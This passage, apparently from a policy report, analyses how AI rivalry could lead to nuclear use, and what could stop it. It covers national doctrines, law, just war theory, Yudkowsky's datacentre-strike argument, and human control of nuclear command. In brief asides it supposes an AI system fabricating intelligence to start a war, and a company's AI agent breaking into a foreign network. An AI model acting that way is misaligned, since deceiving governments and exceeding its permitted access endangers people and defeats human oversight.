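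The plans behind the policy may change more than its wording. Colby wants limited nuclear options suited to regional wars in which American interests are "non-existential", according to the Arms Control Association (2026). In 2022 he and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear attacks on Chinese troops and on China's defence industry. Correll says new options would be for "deterrence, first and foremost", and would make an adversary less likely to use nuclear weapons in a regional war. Liang notes that neither official made clear whether the United States might use these weapons first.

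### Russia, China and others

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints Russia's 2024 doctrine, which lists several conditions besides a nuclear attack that could lead to nuclear use. One is conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Another is any action against important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A third is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones launched en masse have crossed the Russian border.

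China's no-first-use pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances", and Beijing repeated it in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out all five arguments unless an enemy has already used nuclear weapons.

| Argument | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI dominance | No explicit provision | No explicit provision | Ruled out |
| Striking before losing the deterrent | Possible after an attack on nuclear forces, command or warning systems | Possible after an action that would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Ruled out |
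| Answering a non-nuclear attack | Possible in extreme circumstances | Possible if the attack meets one of the listed conditions | Ruled out |
| Ending a losing war | Possible if vital interests are at stake | Possible if sovereignty or territory is under critical threat | Ruled out |
| Supreme emergency | "Extreme circumstances" could cover it | Only if it meets a listed condition | Ruled out |

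None of the three policies has a separate rule for AI. Whether they apply depends on an attack's target and how much damage it does. If AI agents disabled Russia's early-warning radars, the attack would fit the condition about disrupting a nuclear response, even if nobody fired a missile. If they blacked out Moscow without affecting nuclear forces, it would be less clear whether the Russian policy applied, because the clause on threats to sovereignty refers to "conventional weapons" and the doctrine leaves unclear whether malware is one. The American wording covers a blackout more clearly. A corrupted AI training run would be hard to fit under either policy, unless a government claimed that its AI project was vital infrastructure.

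The American and Russian policies also focus on attacks, and give little support for striking a rival because of what it might soon be able to do. The 2018 American review considers breakthroughs that would make nuclear forces or their command "highly vulnerable", but treats them as a reason to change American forces, policy and posture. The Russian doctrine counts a rival's missile defences and anti-satellite weapons among the risks that deterrence should neutralise, but does not list their existence as a condition for nuclear use.

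Britain comes closest to a rule about new technology. It promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserves the right to review this promise if emerging technologies could have an impact comparable to that of chemical or biological weapons. The clause does not mention AI, but a future government could apply it to AI.

France rejects nuclear use for conquest, coercion or military advantage, but allows for a "nuclear warning" to make an attacker stop if it has misjudged France's vital interests. This is an official version of the argument for ending a war with a limited strike, although France would give the warning only once and only in self-defence.

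Nuclear doctrine mainly shows which justifications officials have prepared, and it is a poor guide to what leaders would do. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all deliberately leave some uncertainty about when they would use nuclear weapons, and China could abandon its no-first-use pledge in a crisis.

### When a state may use force

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exception is self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, confirmed that these rules apply to every kind of weapon. Self-defence must also be necessary, and proportionate to the attack.

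States disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Some governments now claim a right to act at the last opportunity to stop an expected attack, even if the attack is not imminent. But even this broader claim requires an expected attack, and a rival building powerful AI may not intend one.

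When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it called the attack self-defence, but the UN Security Council condemned it, with American support. A government that bombed a great power's AI project would probably also claim self-defence.

It is also unclear whether a cyberattack counts as an armed attack. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. Many governments and lawyers apply the same test to cyber operations. Malware that caused deaths and destruction on the scale of a bombing raid would probably qualify, but stealing an AI model would not. Lawyers would probably disagree about corrupting a training run, which might cost a company billions without hurting anybody or breaking any equipment, though most would hesitate to call it an armed attack.

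### What the law says about nuclear weapons

A state acting in self-defence must still obey the laws of war. It may not attack civilians or use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. When it attacks a military target, the harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. This proportionality rule applies to each attack, whereas proportionality in self-defence applies to the response as a whole.

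The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that no rule of international law specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, that none bans them completely. It held that using them would "generally" break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was in danger. The judges split seven to seven on these last two points, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to adopt them.

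The judges split evenly, but not into supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons. Judge Gilbert Guillaume voted against the finding because he thought states clearly had a right to use nuclear weapons if that was their only way to survive. He argued that where the law is silent, states are free to act. Bedjaoui voted for it but warned against reading it as permission, and thought it rash to put a state's survival above humanity's. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer thought nuclear use could be lawful as a last resort, but only within an "extremely narrow" margin.

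Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, reasoned that if nuclear use could be lawful at all, necessity and proportionality would confine it to cases where a state's survival was at stake. Vaguer references to "vital security interests" would not widen the exception. This is a serious problem for Colby's plans, because a nuclear attack in a war that did not threaten a state's survival would fall outside even the case the Court left open. An American lawyer could reply that the opinion is not binding, and that a small weapon used on warships far from land would kill few civilians. That reply helps show that the strike would distinguish between military targets and civilians, but it does less to show that the strike was necessary.

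A rival's growing dominance would not meet the first legal requirement for self-defense, because another country's technological progress is not an armed attack. A government would have to claim that the rival's dominance meant the end of its own state. But a state could lose most of its influence and still survive, and predicting that it will lose its independence is not evidence of an imminent attack.

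A state that uses nuclear weapons to save its deterrent has a better case if a disarming attack has already begun. If it has only found malware in its command network, it may be reacting to espionage. It also has to show that losing the deterrent would threaten its survival. Most states survive without nuclear weapons, though one already fighting a nuclear-armed enemy might reasonably feel less secure.

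A cyberattack that kills thousands of people would probably give the victim state a right to self-defence, but the state would still need to explain how a nuclear strike would stop the malware. Retaliating for revenge after the attack is over is not self-defence. If more attacks are coming, conventional weapons or disconnecting the affected networks might be enough to stop them.

Whether a state that is losing a war can justify nuclear use depends largely on who started it. An invaded country might be able to argue that its survival is at stake, but a country that invaded its neighbour, as Russia does in the Estonia experiment described earlier, cannot claim self-defence when others help the victim.

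### Just war theory and supreme emergency

Just war theory is a tradition of moral argument about when war is right and how soldiers should fight it. In its usual form, it requires that a war have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, that force be a last resort, and that the harm not be out of proportion to the good achieved. It also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

Walzer accepts that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He rejects war merely to preserve a balance of power. A rival's AI laboratory could make waiting much more dangerous even if the rival does not clearly intend harm. The rival might sincerely say that it wants superintelligence for medicine, but its intentions could change once nobody could resist it.

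Supreme emergency is an exception to the ban on attacking civilians. Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities when Britain was fighting almost alone and had few other ways to hurt Nazi Germany. He thinks the exception no longer applied once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, although the heaviest bombing came later. He also thinks it did not justify bombing Hiroshima, because Japan did not pose a comparable threat and the United States could have offered terms instead of demanding unconditional surrender.

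A world under permanent AI-enabled tyranny might be horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard. But while British leaders in 1940 could see how Nazi Germany treated the countries it had conquered, leaders facing a rival's AI project would have to predict that the AI would work, that it would give lasting control and that the rival would use that control monstrously. If each prediction had a 50 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. That is far too high to ignore, but a weak basis for killing perhaps millions of people.

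Both sides could also use this argument. Washington might fear permanent Chinese rule while Beijing feared permanent American rule, and each could sincerely call its own position a supreme emergency. Defenders of the argument can answer that perhaps only one side would be right about the other's intentions, but neither government could safely let its enemy decide which side that was.

Even Walzer thinks that leaders who kill to save their people in a supreme emergency bear guilt for those deaths. In Guillaume's legal view, by contrast, a state that uses its last means of survival has done nothing unlawful.

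### Risking nuclear war to prevent extinction

The best-known argument for accepting nuclear risk to stop AI comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. His 2023 Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an international ban on large training runs and a willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange".

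Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that kept researching advanced AI. Yudkowsky rejected this reading. He said that the allies should be ready to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. His argument therefore supports risking a nuclear attack by another country, but not launching one.

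The underlying comparison is between two chances of disaster. Let p be the chance that an AI project causes human extinction if nobody stops it, and e the chance that an attack prevents this for good. Let r be the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and k the harm of a nuclear war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. If only these disasters count, the attack is worthwhile when

p × e > r × k.

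If r is 10 per cent and a nuclear war is half as bad as extinction, the attack must reduce the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points to be justified.

| Chance of extinction without an attack (p) | Chance that the attack prevents it (e) | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Worth a 5-point cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 points | Yes |
| 95% | 2% | 1.9 points | No |
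| 10% | 60% | 6 points | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | No |

These values are invented, but they show that believing in a high risk of extinction is not enough to justify an attack unless the attack would also reduce that risk. If it delays the project by two years and starts a secret race to rebuild, e might be close to zero, and the attack could even raise the chance of extinction.

The result also depends on k. People who give great weight to future generations may choose a low k, because they think survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, whereas extinction would be permanent. If k is 0.01, the attack needs to reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, and it comes out ahead in all four rows. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a leader could use this reasoning to support almost any attack.

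A low k could also support using nuclear weapons if they were more likely than conventional ones to destroy the project. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion partly because he sees no reason to use nuclear weapons on a data centre that an ordinary airstrike could destroy. His argument is convincing for a building above ground but weaker for a project in a deep bunker, where he would have to rely more on the value of preserving the taboo against nuclear use.

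Some critics think the threat would fail because giving in to one ultimatum would invite more, and the threatened country might hide its data centres and speed up its research. Yudkowsky answers that states should announce such limits well in advance so that nobody crosses them by mistake. Clear limits would help deter a rival that doubted the allies' resolve, but would do less to deter a government that thought the ban was a pretext for keeping it weak.

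Another objection is that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. Governments could spend heavily on AI safety, cut off chip supplies or impose sanctions. Yudkowsky's allies would presumably try these measures first, so the objection matters most if leaders use the threat of extinction to justify skipping them.

The policy could also punish people who had threatened nobody. Suppose a small country that never signed the ban builds a data centre to search for medicines. Yudkowsky argues that enforcing a treaty is lawful force, not ordinary violence, but he concedes that using it against a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. A reader commenting on a copy of his article knew of no treaty that allows force against a non-member that has not attacked anyone. The UN Security Council could in principle authorise such force, but China, France,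 Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it.

False evidence would be especially dangerous. An enemy, or an AI system trying to start a war between its opponents, could fabricate signs of a secret data centre. Such a fabrication would be more useful the more willing the allies were to attack on a warning.

### How data centres and engineers become targets

In his article on an existential AI contest, Zweibelson describes AI as the greatest weapon humans will ever create. He imagines a future in which the US Supreme Court lets the government take over AI companies because of "existential weapon-like threats to civilization". If AI is literally a weapon, then data centres are weapons factories, their engineers are munitions workers and the power grid is part of the supply line.

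The laws of war set a narrower test. A building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre used to choose missile targets could meet this test during a war. An attack on one that trains a general model an army might use in several years would be much harder to justify. Calling the contest existential hides this difference by treating a possible future use as certain.

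Power grids usually serve both soldiers and civilians. An attacker may be able to show that cutting power to a military data centre brings an advantage, but it must weigh that advantage against the harm to patients, water systems and homes that would also lose electricity. The greater the advantage it expects, the more civilian harm it can justify. If it thinks it is saving civilisation, almost no number of deaths will seem excessive.

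Engineers are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces or take a direct part in the fighting. An engineer who operates an AI system during an attack might lose protection while doing so, but one who improves a chatbot that the army later buys would not. Walzer distinguishes between people who make what soldiers need to fight and people who make what soldiers need to live. He thinks munitions workers can be attacked in their factories but not at home. AI engineers are hard to classify this way because the same program may choose bombing targets and schedule food deliveries.

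None of this would justify a nuclear attack on a data centre in a city, even if the data centre were a lawful target, because the explosion would kill people who had nothing to do with it. Such an attack could also give the victim a justification for nuclear retaliation. Under American policy, a non-nuclear attack on the power grid might do the same. An attacker that regarded the grid as an ordinary military target could therefore give the United States grounds for nuclear retaliation without meaning to.

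### When a rival may soon find every submarine

Suppose a state, like Britain, keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, with at least one always at sea. Its intelligence agency reports an even chance that a rival's AI will be able to track all four within a year. The two countries are at peace, and the rival has made no threat. The state considers negotiation, sabotage of the tracking system, a conventional attack on the system's data centre and sensors, and a nuclear attack.

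| Option | Doctrine | Law | Just war theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | No conflict | Lawful | Required if it has a reasonable chance |
| Sabotage | Outside nuclear doctrine | Probably unlawful in peacetime; the rival may call it a use of force if it causes damage | Easier to defend if nobody is hurt and talks have failed |
| Conventional attack | Outside nuclear doctrine | Unlawful unless an attack on the state is imminent | Hard to defend without evidence that the rival intends to attack |
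| Nuclear attack | No clear support for striking first over a future capability | Unlawful on these facts | Fails last resort and proportionality, and probably kills many civilians |

Following a submarine in international waters is not an armed attack, and navies have done it for decades. The state's fear is reasonable, because the rival could later sink its submarines within minutes, but the rival might want the tracking system only as a precaution.

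A rough comparison of consequences also favours the milder options. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival's tracking system works, and a 5 per cent chance that the rival would use a working system to start a nuclear war. Doing nothing then carries a 2.5 per cent risk of nuclear war. For each option, the table adds the risk that remains to the risk that the option itself causes a nuclear war. In the last column, the state believes that the rival would certainly attack once the system worked, so the risk of doing nothing rises to 50 per cent.

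| Option | Chance of stopping the system | Chance that the option itself causes nuclear war | Approximate total risk | Total if the rival would certainly attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 30% | 0% | 1.8% | 35% |
| Sabotage | 50% | 1% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Conventional attack | 70% | 10% | 10.8% | 25% |
| Nuclear attack | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All the values are invented, except that a nuclear attack is by definition the start of a nuclear war. Greater fear changes the order of the first three options, and a very frightened government might prefer a conventional attack to talks. Nuclear use comes last in both cases because it causes the disaster the state wants to avoid. A government could prefer it only if it thought a nuclear war it started would be much less destructive than one its rival started, perhaps because a first strike could disarm the rival. Four submarines are unlikely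 to disarm a great power.

The state can also adapt. A French review reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argues that having both aircraft and submarines protects France's deterrent from a breakthrough in submarine detection. Building an air force with nuclear weapons would take longer than a year, but the state could add decoys, change its patrol routes or ask a nuclear-armed ally for a temporary guarantee. As long as these measures are available, neither a legal claim of necessity nor a moral claim of last resort is convincing.

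If war broke out, the rival's sensors and the computers that process their data would become military targets, so the state could lawfully attack them with conventional weapons if it took care to spare civilians. Talks would still be worthwhile, though the rival would have less reason to give up a system that was helping it win.

If the rival then began sinking the submarines, the state could make its strongest case for using its deterrent before losing it. American and Russian doctrines would both allow a nuclear response to such an attack on their own forces. The state could also argue that its survival was at stake, the case the Court left open, provided that the rival threatened its existence and not only its submarines. Even then, the law would favour a strike on the ships and bases carrying out the attack, but a submarine captain with minutes left might only have orders to strike the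 rival's cities.

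## What could stop the escalation

Different constraints act at different steps between rivalry and nuclear war. Each has some evidence behind it, and AI weakens several of them.

| Step | Main constraints | How they could stop escalation | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-kinetic competition | A channel for reporting AI incidents; pledges not to hack NC3 | The victim learns that an intrusion was an accident, or never suffers one | The other government does not know what its companies' AI did, or the victim does not believe its explanation |
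| Limited armed attack | Hotlines; arms control | Each side can explain what it is attacking and where it will stop | Nobody answers, or the attacker lies |
| General conventional war | Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Conventional attacks leave nuclear forces alone | Separation costs money, and some states want the protection that shared systems give |
| First nuclear use | Human control; the nuclear taboo; independent checks on warnings | Someone refuses to launch or recognises a false alarm | That person sees only what a machine has selected, or thinks nuclear use is justified |
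| All-out nuclear exchange | Forces that can wait; communications that survive | Leaders can pause and negotiate after the first explosions | Leaders die, lose contact with their forces or expect another strike |

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will decide on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France have a broader policy of keeping people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. Messmer suggests that all nuclear-armed states could adopt the Biden-Xi promise, separately if a joint statement proves too hard.

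Cold War history gives some support to these promises of human control. Petrov dismissed a false alarm because he judged that a real attack would not look like the one his warning system reported. But human control does not guarantee restraint. In 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding in November 2026, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first rule would cover even a drone choosing to fire at a single lorry, but the second might let AI choose thousands of targets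 once a president had approved the war.

American law adds little protection. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November. Such laws could stop the Pentagon from automating a launch, but they would not affect a rival's system.

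The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 when it adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems that use AI as a whole, not only of the decision to launch. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would do this.

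Mexico proposed the text, which passed in committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* sets out how the nuclear-armed states voted and why:

| State | Vote | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
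| Russia | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the issue among themselves first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None given |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other recognised nuclear powers' reasons |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out other nuclear risks from AI, and differences between states' command systems |
| India | Abstained | None given |

None of these reasons suggests a wish to let machines launch nuclear weapons. But several of these states want to use AI in warning and planning, and a vote in favour would have invited questions about that. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that American diplomats feared the broader resolution would lead to centralised global control of the technology.

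### AI that shapes warnings and options

A leader can decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and still depend on AI for nearly everything that informs the decision. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, calls human control necessary but insufficient. He warns that an algorithm may give commanders a list of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. If a program cuts twenty possible responses to three and drops "wait an hour", a leader who chooses freely among the three may never think of waiting.

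The British and French policy covers the information behind a decision, but a government could claim to meet it by having an officer read out a machine's conclusion. Kimball notes that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definitions of human control or means of holding each other to the principle. Meanwhile, their use of AI is growing. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), he quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission.

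The quality of human control can matter as much as whether it exists. Suppose a warning system falsely reports an attack on 1 per cent of days during a crisis. If officers can show leaders the raw data, and leaders reject 90 per cent of the false reports, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 days is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999^30). If leaders see only a confident summary and reject 20 per cent, the risk is about 21 per cent (1 − 0.992^30). A person makes the decision in both cases, so both would fulfil a government's promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions.

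Promises of human control are also hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether the software connected to it waits for a human order. Inspectors would have to examine some of a state's most secret computers, and what they learned could help their own government attack those computers. Even if the inspectors found nothing wrong, the state could install different software after they left.

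Physical safeguards would be easier to inspect than software because an inspector could check a key or a cable without reading secret code. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, lists proposals to disconnect launch systems from networks that run AI and to require two people with mechanical keys. Intelligence data would reach command centres only through one-way links, which physically prevent anything from travelling back. These links would protect the launch system better than the leader's judgement, because they could still carry false information into the command centre.

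### The nuclear taboo

Leaders with full control of their nuclear weapons may still refuse to use them because doing so seems wrong or unthinkable. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although none of the enemies it fought on the ground had any. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation and military calculations cannot fully explain this restraint.

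Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that a norm against nuclear use developed after 1945, partly through anti-nuclear movements and diplomacy. The norm was weak during the Korean War, when American leaders repeatedly discussed using nuclear weapons, but by 1991 they barely considered it an option. The taboo makes nuclear use more politically damaging, and it can also keep leaders from thinking of it at all. An AI system that generates every militarily plausible option could undo this second effect by including nuclear use among the options it shows them.

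Other scholars describe a tradition rather than a taboo. T. V. Paul argues that states have held back largely to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent. A leader who holds back for the sake of reputation might still use nuclear weapons if defeat looked worse. It is hard to tell from the historical record whether a taboo or a tradition has restrained leaders, since either motive would lead to the same behavior.

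Survey experiments suggest that the American public's aversion to nuclear use is weaker than a taboo would imply. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about attacking a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to succeed.

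Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a war that began when Iran attacked an American warship. Respondents chose between continuing an invasion expected to kill 20,000 more Americans and dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill two million. In Slovic and Lin's more recent Iran experiment, described earlier, around 30 per cent supported a nuclear strike. The two experiments used different wording, so the lower figure does not show that the taboo has grown stronger.

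Later studies have qualified these findings without overturning them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that Americans were less willing to support such attacks when the survey drew their attention to legal and ethical rules. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear explosion also reduced support. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar surveys in Britain, France and Israel and found that willingness to use nuclear weapons is not limited to Americans.

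There is also some evidence that people with more responsibility are more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War war games and found that the American officials and experts who played them were generally unwilling to do so. That is reassuring, but the players knew the war was imaginary and had no AI adviser listing nuclear options.

The war in Ukraine suggests that other countries can help enforce the norm against nuclear use. In autumn 2022, when American officials feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons, Xi publicly opposed their use or threatened use. Russia depended on trade with China, so his view mattered. But Washington was also warning Moscow of severe consequences, and Russia may never have intended to use nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how much the norm contributed to Russia's restraint.

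In a war between the United States and China, neither could rely on the other's closest partners to stay neutral and apply that pressure. The losing side might also convince itself that exploding a small nuclear weapon over warships would hardly break the taboo. Planning such strikes in advance, as Colby has recommended, makes this easier.

### Hotlines and the AI-incident channel

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. American carriers launched aircraft to help, and President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, before the Soviets could mistake them for an attack on Egypt.

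A hotline can help stop escalation only if both sides answer it, and China has not always done so in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders may think that guaranteed communication would make it safer for American forces to operate near China. If so, they refuse to talk partly to discourage those operations.

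In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. They could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council called an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

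The channel could help most with the kind of accident described earlier, in which a company's AI agent breaks into another country's network. Washington could tell Beijing which agent was responsible, what it had copied and when the company had shut it down. Beijing could then check this against its own records. An admission before Beijing found the intrusion would be much more believable than a denial afterwards.

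Washington can only report AI incidents and dangerous capabilities that it knows about. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report either to the government. Bills that would require it have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no reporting deadlines. The federal centre that tests AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

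China has stronger regulation but divides it among several bodies, including its internet regulator and its industry and science ministries. Lee and Hedlin note that it has no single centre for AI safety. An American warning might therefore reach an office that could not check it or pass it quickly to the armed forces. A company may also cause the longest delay, judging by the three months OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

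Distrust could make the channel less useful even if information moved quickly, because each false report of an accident would make later true ones less believable. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks in the same interview in which he described the agreement on human involvement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation on the day they met in Shenzhen.

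### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. It also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, required regular data exchanges and banned interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

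The limits made a disarming attack harder. An attacker that aimed three warheads at each of 300 silos would need 900, or 58 per cent of the deployed warheads the treaty allowed. Without a limit, it can add warheads to existing missiles and keep more in reserve. Inspections also gave each side some reason to trust its estimates of the other's forces. Better intelligence, perhaps aided by AI, may replace part of what the inspections provided, but a government can dismiss its own satellite analysis more easily than a count both sides have accepted.

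Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). After meeting Xi and Putin on 19 November 2026, Trump called cutting America's arsenal "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", Cyprus Mail reported in *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

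The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They announced no limits or other specific measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). All five recognised nuclear powers had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

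Earlier talks collapsed because of other disputes. China abandoned nuclear arms control talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington broke off talks with Moscow because of Ukraine. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at the November 2026 summit. The mechanism would be most valuable in a crisis over Taiwan, but that is also when Beijing has been most inclined to stop talking.

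### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Limits on AI would be harder to check than limits on missiles. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control depends on how easily states can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply each sector relies on it. If the uses look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch cheating. If the armed forces and the economy both rely heavily on the technology, a close look will also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

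The same AI chips and models can run a bank or choose targets, so Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. For example, an army might run its models only in marked data centres, on separate networks, and leave civilian sites open to inspection.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large data centres, ten of which do military work. A rival's intelligence agency identifies nine of the ten but mistakes 10 per cent of the civilian sites for military ones. It would suspect 108 sites, and only 8 per cent of them would be military. If clearer separation between military and civilian sites reduced the error rate for civilian sites to 0.1 per cent, the agency would suspect about ten sites, and 90 per cent of them would be military. The separation would make an agreement easier to verify and a false accusation less likely. In a war, it would also give an attacker less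 reason to bomb civilian data centres.

Both armed forces and companies have reasons to resist separating military from civilian data centres. Armed forces want the best commercial models, as the American use of Claude in Maven showed, and separate data centres would cost more. A government might also worry that marked military sites would be easy targets. Even with separate data centres, a state could still copy a civilian model onto military computers, so an agreement would have to focus on things that are hard to move, such as large clusters of chips.

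### Keeping nuclear systems apart

Separating nuclear from conventional forces would remove some of the ambiguity that drove the hypothetical war over Taiwan. China could use different missiles for nuclear and conventional warheads, and different transmitters for its nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines. The United States already plans a similar separation in space. Its AEHF communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, but it plans to divide those tasks between two new kinds of satellite.

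Separation also has a military disadvantage. Once an enemy can tell which satellites serve nuclear forces, it can avoid them in a conventional war, but it can also single them out for attack. States that rely on entanglement to protect their conventional forces, as China may, would lose that protection. They might accept separation more readily if the other side promised not to attack their nuclear systems.

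Such a promise has a limited precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, even in years of severe tension. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and similar sites, but not nuclear weapons or their command posts. It may have lasted partly because neither side had much reason to bomb a reactor and spread radiation near its own border.

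A promise not to hack NC3 would be harder to keep. Intelligence agencies want to know whether an enemy is about to launch, and their intrusions stay secret until someone finds them. A state would also need to keep its companies' AI agents out of these systems. Still, giving up secret access to an enemy's NC3 might make leaders more careful. In the earlier war game by Schneider and colleagues, teams with such access became overconfident.

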